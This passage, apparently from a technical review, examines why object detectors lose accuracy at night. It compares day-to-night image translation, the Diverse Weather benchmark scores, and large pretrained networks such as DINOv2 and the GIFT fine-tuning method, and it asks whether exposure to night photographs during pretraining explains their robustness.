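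To suppress the invented objects, Li and colleagues trained part of the system to mark every pixel that looks like a labelled class. Training penalises the translator if such a pixel lies outside the boxes carried over from the day image. A further step pushes the translator's internal features at that pixel away from the average features of real cars, signals and other classes at night. The translated images raised the overall score from 13.75 to 14.11 without these two measures and to 17.40 with both, close to the night-trained detector's 17.86.

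Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on removing the translator's mistakes. An experimenter who tried only the version without these measures could easily have concluded that night-time appearance hardly mattered. But the full method learns what cars and signals look like at night from labelled night images, an advantage that a day-trained detector lacks. Its success shows that better translations make better training images, but not how well a detector would do without night-time labels.

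Even with the best translations, the score for traffic lights remained 3.4 points below the night-trained detector's. By day, a camera records a signal's dark housing, its pole and the lit lamp. At night, the housing often disappears into the sky, leaving a glowing disc that may resemble a tail light or a shop sign. A detector that learned the signal's outline from daytime images would have little to match, while one trained on real night images could learn the colour, size and position of the glow.

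## Whether large pretrained models still lose accuracy at night

Researchers can start from a network pretrained on a much larger and more varied collection of photographs instead of altering the training images. Detectors built this way score far higher at night than those of 2022. But their daytime scores have risen too, and one of the best still scores about 13 points lower on clear nights than on clear days, a loss of a sixth of its daytime score.

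### The Diverse Weather benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from Diverse Weather, a benchmark that Wu and Deng introduced in 2022. Researchers train a detector on clear daytime images and test it in four other conditions. The detector has to find seven classes: cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles, riders and people. *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* (2022) lists the images and their sources.

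| Condition | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 19,395 for training, 8,313 for testing | BDD100K |
| Clear night | 26,158 | BDD100K |
| Rainy dusk | 3,501 | BDD100K, with rendered rain |
| Rainy night | 2,494 | BDD100K, with rendered rain |
| Foggy day | 3,775 | Foggy Cityscapes and Adverse-Weather |

*Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the fog in Foggy Cityscapes as artificial and the Adverse-Weather images as real.

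The clear-night images are the best test of a change in light because they are unaltered photographs from the same collection as the training images. The two sets still show different scenes, as they do throughout BDD100K.

The benchmark includes no model trained on night images for comparison, so its scores show only the raw drop in accuracy. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *DoubleAUG* (2023) reports that the published dataset had no fixed split between training and test images, so the paper had to create its own.

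### Clear-night scores from 2022 to 2026

Early methods generally used networks pretrained on ImageNet. A 2023 method, CLIP the Gap, used CLIP instead, along with written descriptions of the test conditions. *FOUND* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, November 2025) built on that method. *GIFT* (October 2026) adapts DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled photographs. The table gives mean AP50, and its last column shows the night score as a share of the day score. The ordinary Faster R-CNN appears twice because the two papers report different scores for it.

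| Method | Detector | Pretraining | Day | Night | Raw drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, from FOUND | Faster R-CNN | ImageNet | 48.1 | 34.4 | 13.7 | 72% |
| Ordinary training, from GIFT | Faster R-CNN | ImageNet | 56.2 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 64% |
| Wu and Deng | Faster R-CNN | ImageNet | 56.1 | 36.6 | 19.5 | 65% |
| CLIP the Gap | Faster R-CNN type | CLIP | 51.3 | 36.9 | 14.4 | 72% |
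| FOUND | Faster R-CNN type | CLIP | 53.5 | 39.1 | 14.4 | 73% |
| GIFT | Faster R-CNN | DINOv2 | 73.9 | 61.7 | 12.2 | 83% |
| GIFT | DETR type | DINOv2 | 76.0 | 63.3 | 12.7 | 83% |

Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them, while DETR-type detectors predict a set of boxes directly.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which paper supplies the baseline. *GIFT* and *FOUND* report scores for the ordinary detector that differ by 1.4 points at night and 8.1 by day. The new method's drop from day to night is 8.2 points smaller than the ordinary detector's in *GIFT*, but only 1.5 points smaller than in *FOUND*. The share of the daytime score kept at night rises in both comparisons, so large-scale pretraining probably reduces the loss at night, though by an uncertain amount.

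A small raw drop can also result from a poor daytime score. SoMA, another method for adapting large pretrained networks, scored 49.3 by day and 41.9 at night with Faster R-CNN, a drop of 7.4 points. With a DETR-type detector, it scored 69.4 by day and 59.3 at night. That drop was larger, at 10.1 points, even though the night score was 17.4 points higher.

A small drop is also possible without a large pretrained network. G-NAS, a 2024 method that automatically searches for a network design, scored 56.1 by day and 45.0 at night. Its drop of 11.1 points is smaller than GIFT's, and it kept 80% of its daytime score. Other methods without DINOv2 had lower night scores. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) reports 40.2 for a detector trained on generated images that included realistic headlight reflections.

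### Changing surface appearance in FOUND

FOUND is especially relevant here because it changes how surfaces look but leaves contours in place. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its light and dark bands. The positions of edges depend mostly on phase, while amplitude carries much of the texture and lighting. FOUND mixes the amplitudes of one training image with those of another, keeps the first image's phases and converts the result back into an image.

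If this taught the detector to rely on contours, accuracy should have improved more at night than by day, but FOUND beat CLIP the Gap by 2.2 points in both tests. Wang, Deng and colleagues attribute the night-time gain to greater tolerance of changes in lighting, but one would expect a generally better detector to gain equally by day.

Mixing the amplitudes of every training image raised the day score from 51.3 to 51.7 and lowered the night score from 36.9 to 35.9. The full method alters only half the images and also trains the detector to give objects of the same class similar features. Both images in each mixture were taken by day, so the mixing could not expose the detector to night-time contrast. This makes the result weak evidence that relying on shape does not help at night.

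### The nearest thing to a night-trained reference

Lee and colleagues retrained several of these methods on clear day and clear night images together. CLIP the Gap then scored 45.0 by day and 43.9 at night. Its night score was 7 points higher than after daytime training alone, though its day score was lower. About half of its original 14.4-point drop may therefore have been a transfer gap.

In the same experiment, OA-DG, a 2024 method, scored 36.6 at night after training on both day and night images. This is harder to explain, because *GIFT* reports a higher score, 38.0, for daytime training. Lee and colleagues used a smaller network than many of the original studies, which may have hidden some of the benefit of night training.

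The image counts are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues list 7,756 night images for training and 27,961 for testing, a total of 35,717, but BDD100K has only 31,900 labelled night images. Unless one of the counts is wrong, some images must have been in both sets, which would make the night scores too high.

### How GIFT adapts DINOv2

DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Each of its 24 layers uses matrices of weights to update every vector with information from the others. GIFT keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to the matrices in the last 16 layers, which adds 0.52 million trainable parameters to a network of about 300 million.

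It is built from Householder reflections. For a vector v of length 1, the reflection is

H = I − 2vvᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. H reverses the part of a vector that points along v and leaves the rest alone. If v is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), and its length is still 5. Angles between vectors don't change either, because HᵀH = I and so

(Hx)ᵀ(Hy) = xᵀHᵀHy = xᵀy

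GIFT multiplies six reflections together to make a matrix R, and training chooses the vector v for each. If W is an original weight matrix, the new one is

W + μ · g ⊙ (RW − W) + λ · SW

Here g sets how much of the change each output channel receives, S rescales each channel, and μ and λ set the overall strength of the two corrections. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each channel by its own value of g.

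This combination preserves lengths and angles only approximately. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, but their midpoint, (0, 4), has length 4. The researchers acknowledge that the method allows some controlled changes of this kind, which let the network adapt to its new task.

They argue that the geometry of DINOv2's features captures what objects are, whatever the weather or light, and that unrestricted training on one condition damages that geometry. "Geometry" here means the lengths and angles of vectors inside the network, not the outlines of objects, so features with stable geometry could still encode texture.

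As evidence, the researchers measured how much different methods changed the correlations between DINOv2's feature channels. GIFT changed them by 0.081, LoRA (a widely used fine-tuning method) by 0.11, and Cauvis (the previous best method on this benchmark) by 0.19. GIFT changed them least and had the highest night score. But Cauvis changed them most and still beat LoRA at night, 61.2 to 59.3, so preserving the correlations can't be the whole explanation.

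Most of GIFT's robustness was already present in DINOv2. A DETR-type detector trained on top of an unchanged DINOv2 scored 71.2 by day and 59.5 at night. GIFT added 4.8 points by day and 3.8 at night, so the gap between day and night grew slightly, from 11.7 to 12.7 points. Another fine-tuning method, Rein, added 1.6 points by day and lost 0.1 at night. Training more of the network on daytime images can therefore improve a detector without making it more robust to darkness.

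### The same detector with different pretraining

In its clearest comparison, *GIFT* combines the same DETR-type detector with each of three large networks, leaving the networks unchanged and training only the detector. One of them, EVA-02, learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of images. Another, SAM, learned to mark out objects and regions.

| Pretrained network | Day | Night | Raw drop | Share kept |
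|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 63.0 | 38.8 | 24.2 | 62% |
| SAM | 69.7 | 52.9 | 16.8 | 76% |
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 59.5 | 11.7 | 84% |

SAM and DINOv2 were 1.5 points apart by day but 6.6 points apart at night. EVA-02 lost more than any detector in the previous table, so large-scale pretraining does not guarantee robustness. Adapting the networks with GIFT raised every score but kept the same order, and the raw drops were 22.4, 17.1 and 12.7.

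SAM was not the most robust of the three networks, even though it was trained to find the boundaries of objects. A network can find boundaries from differences in texture or colour, so this training does not necessarily teach it to rely on shape. The three networks also differ in their training images and design, so the comparison shows that pretraining matters at night, but not which part of it matters.

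Results by class also give little sign that DINOv2 helps by teaching a detector to use large outlines. The table uses the researchers' class groups and shows what share of its daytime score the ordinary Faster R-CNN and GIFT's version each kept at night.

| Classes | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | GIFT with Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Buses and trucks | 66% | 84% |
| Cars and motorcycles | 58% | 81% |
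| People, riders and bicycles | 66% | 85% |

The improvement was about as large for people and bicycles as for buses and trucks. If it came mainly from whole outlines, it should have been greatest for the largest objects, which keep their outlines best in the dark. However, a nearby pedestrian can look larger than a distant truck, so grouping scores by object size in the image would be a better test.

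### Noise still causes large losses

*GIFT* also tests detectors on Cityscapes-C, which applies artificial changes to daytime street images. The objects stay the same, so differences in content can't affect the comparison. All four detectors below use Faster R-CNN, and each score on altered images is an average over five levels of severity.

| Detector | Unaltered | Shot noise | Lower contrast | Brightening | Motion blur |
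|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.2 | 1.1 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| Stylised training | 36.3 | 6.8 | 22.7 | 31.9 | 18.5 |
| Unchanged DINOv2 | 44.0 | 16.3 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 33.1 |
| GIFT | 62.7 | 25.1 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 48.0 |

The ordinary detector and the one built on unchanged DINOv2 had similar scores on unaltered images, so differences in daytime accuracy hardly affect this comparison. At lower contrast, the DINOv2 detector kept 88% of its score and the ordinary detector kept 57%. With shot noise, they kept 37% and 3% respectively.

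Noise may therefore explain more of DINOv2's remaining loss at night than low contrast does. Shifted activations may matter less for DINOv2 than for older networks, but the brightness test makes images lighter, so it doesn't measure how well the network performs on dark ones. Some of the noise is also severe enough to remove objects from the image, and no pretraining could help with that.

Stylised training reduces reliance on texture, but it helped much less than DINOv2. It raised the score with noise from 1.1 to 6.8 and made little difference for the other three changes, so DINOv2's robustness probably doesn't come only from ignoring texture.

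### Using DINOv2 to label night images

*Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* describes a way to pass some of this robustness to a much smaller detector. The researchers first trained a detector on top of an unchanged DINOv2, using only labelled clear-day images. They then used it to predict boxes on unlabelled clear-night images and kept the boxes predicted with at least 80% confidence. Finally, they trained the smaller detector on the day images with their true labels and the night images with the kept boxes as labels.

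Training also pushed the student's features for each part of an image towards DINOv2's features for that part. The student scored 44.1 on clear-night images, compared with 34.9 for Adaptive Teacher, a method in which a running average of the student itself supplies the labels. DINOv2 was needed only during training.

Both methods used 18,310 unlabelled night images, so the 9.2-point gain must come from DINOv2's labels and features. Adaptive Teacher's score of 34.9 is about the same as the scores for an ordinary day-trained Faster R-CNN, although the networks and test images differ. Training on night images may therefore help little if the predicted labels are poor.

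Unlike GIFT, the student also learned from BDD100K's own night images. No person labelled those images, but the student's score still doesn't measure what a detector learns from daytime images alone.

Another result from the study addresses that question more directly. The researchers trained a detector on top of the largest DINOv2 model using only Cityscapes, a set of daytime images, and tested it on ACDC, a set of street images taken in bad conditions. An ordinary detector trained on the same images provides a comparison.

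| Training images and network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary network | 61.2 | 19.7 | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Cityscapes, DINOv2 | 65.8 | 39.4 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| ACDC images of the test condition, ordinary network | 48.6 | 24.6 | 30.5 | 46.0 |

DINOv2 helped most at night, where it doubled the score. It even beat the ordinary network trained on labelled night images, though that network had only 400 of them. The night test had 106 images, so the exact scores are unreliable, but a difference of nearly 20 points is probably not chance.

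### Detectors that take class names as text

Open-vocabulary detectors accept written class names instead of a fixed list, so they can be tested without training on road images. Lee and colleagues tested RegionCLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, in this way, and it scored 15.3 on BDD100K's dawn and dusk images. Training on BDD100K's day images raised that score to 42.8, nearly the same as training on labelled twilight images (43.0). Training on night images raised it to 32.9.

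These results support the earlier evidence that twilight is not much harder than daylight for a day-trained detector, but they don't show how RegionCLIP performs at night. In the simulated surveillance tests, which did include night scenes, the vision-language models also found fewer people after dark. Those models had web-scale pretraining too, so it is again unclear what they had already seen.

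### Night photographs in the pretraining data

All these detectors were trained on labelled road images taken by day, but DINOv2's own training collection is so large that it almost certainly includes many photographs taken at night. None of the comparisons above measures how many. DINOv2 had no labels for those photographs, but it could still learn to give similar features to a car in daylight and a car under a street lamp. A detector using those features would then need only daytime labels to recognise both.

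A model may therefore lose little accuracy at night because it has seen night photographs in training, because it recognises objects by shape, or both. The same uncertainty applies to smaller collections such as COCO. Pretraining on COCO halved one YOLO detector's transfer gap on BDD100K.

To separate these explanations, researchers could pretrain the same network twice on equal numbers of photographs, once with night photographs included and once with daytime photographs in their place. Both networks would then need the same detector, the same daytime road images and the same random changes to brightness and colour during training.

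Removing every night photograph would be difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 million of 100 million pretraining photographs were taken at night. A filter that found 95% to 98% of them, like the one in the test of generated nights, would leave between 100,000 and 250,000. Researchers would also have to decide what to do with twilight scenes and dim indoor photographs.

If the network trained without night photographs lost much more accuracy at night, exposure to such photographs would explain much of the other network's robustness. If it lost about the same, it must have learned something from daytime photographs that also works at night. That could be shape, but also street layout or texture that stays visible under lamps. Removing texture, colour and local shape one at a time, as Burgert and colleagues did, would help show which cues each network depends on.

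A night-trained reference for GIFT would take much less work, because the clear-night images already have labels and the DINOv2 labelling study split them into training and test sets. It would show how much of the remaining drop of about 13 points is a transfer gap.
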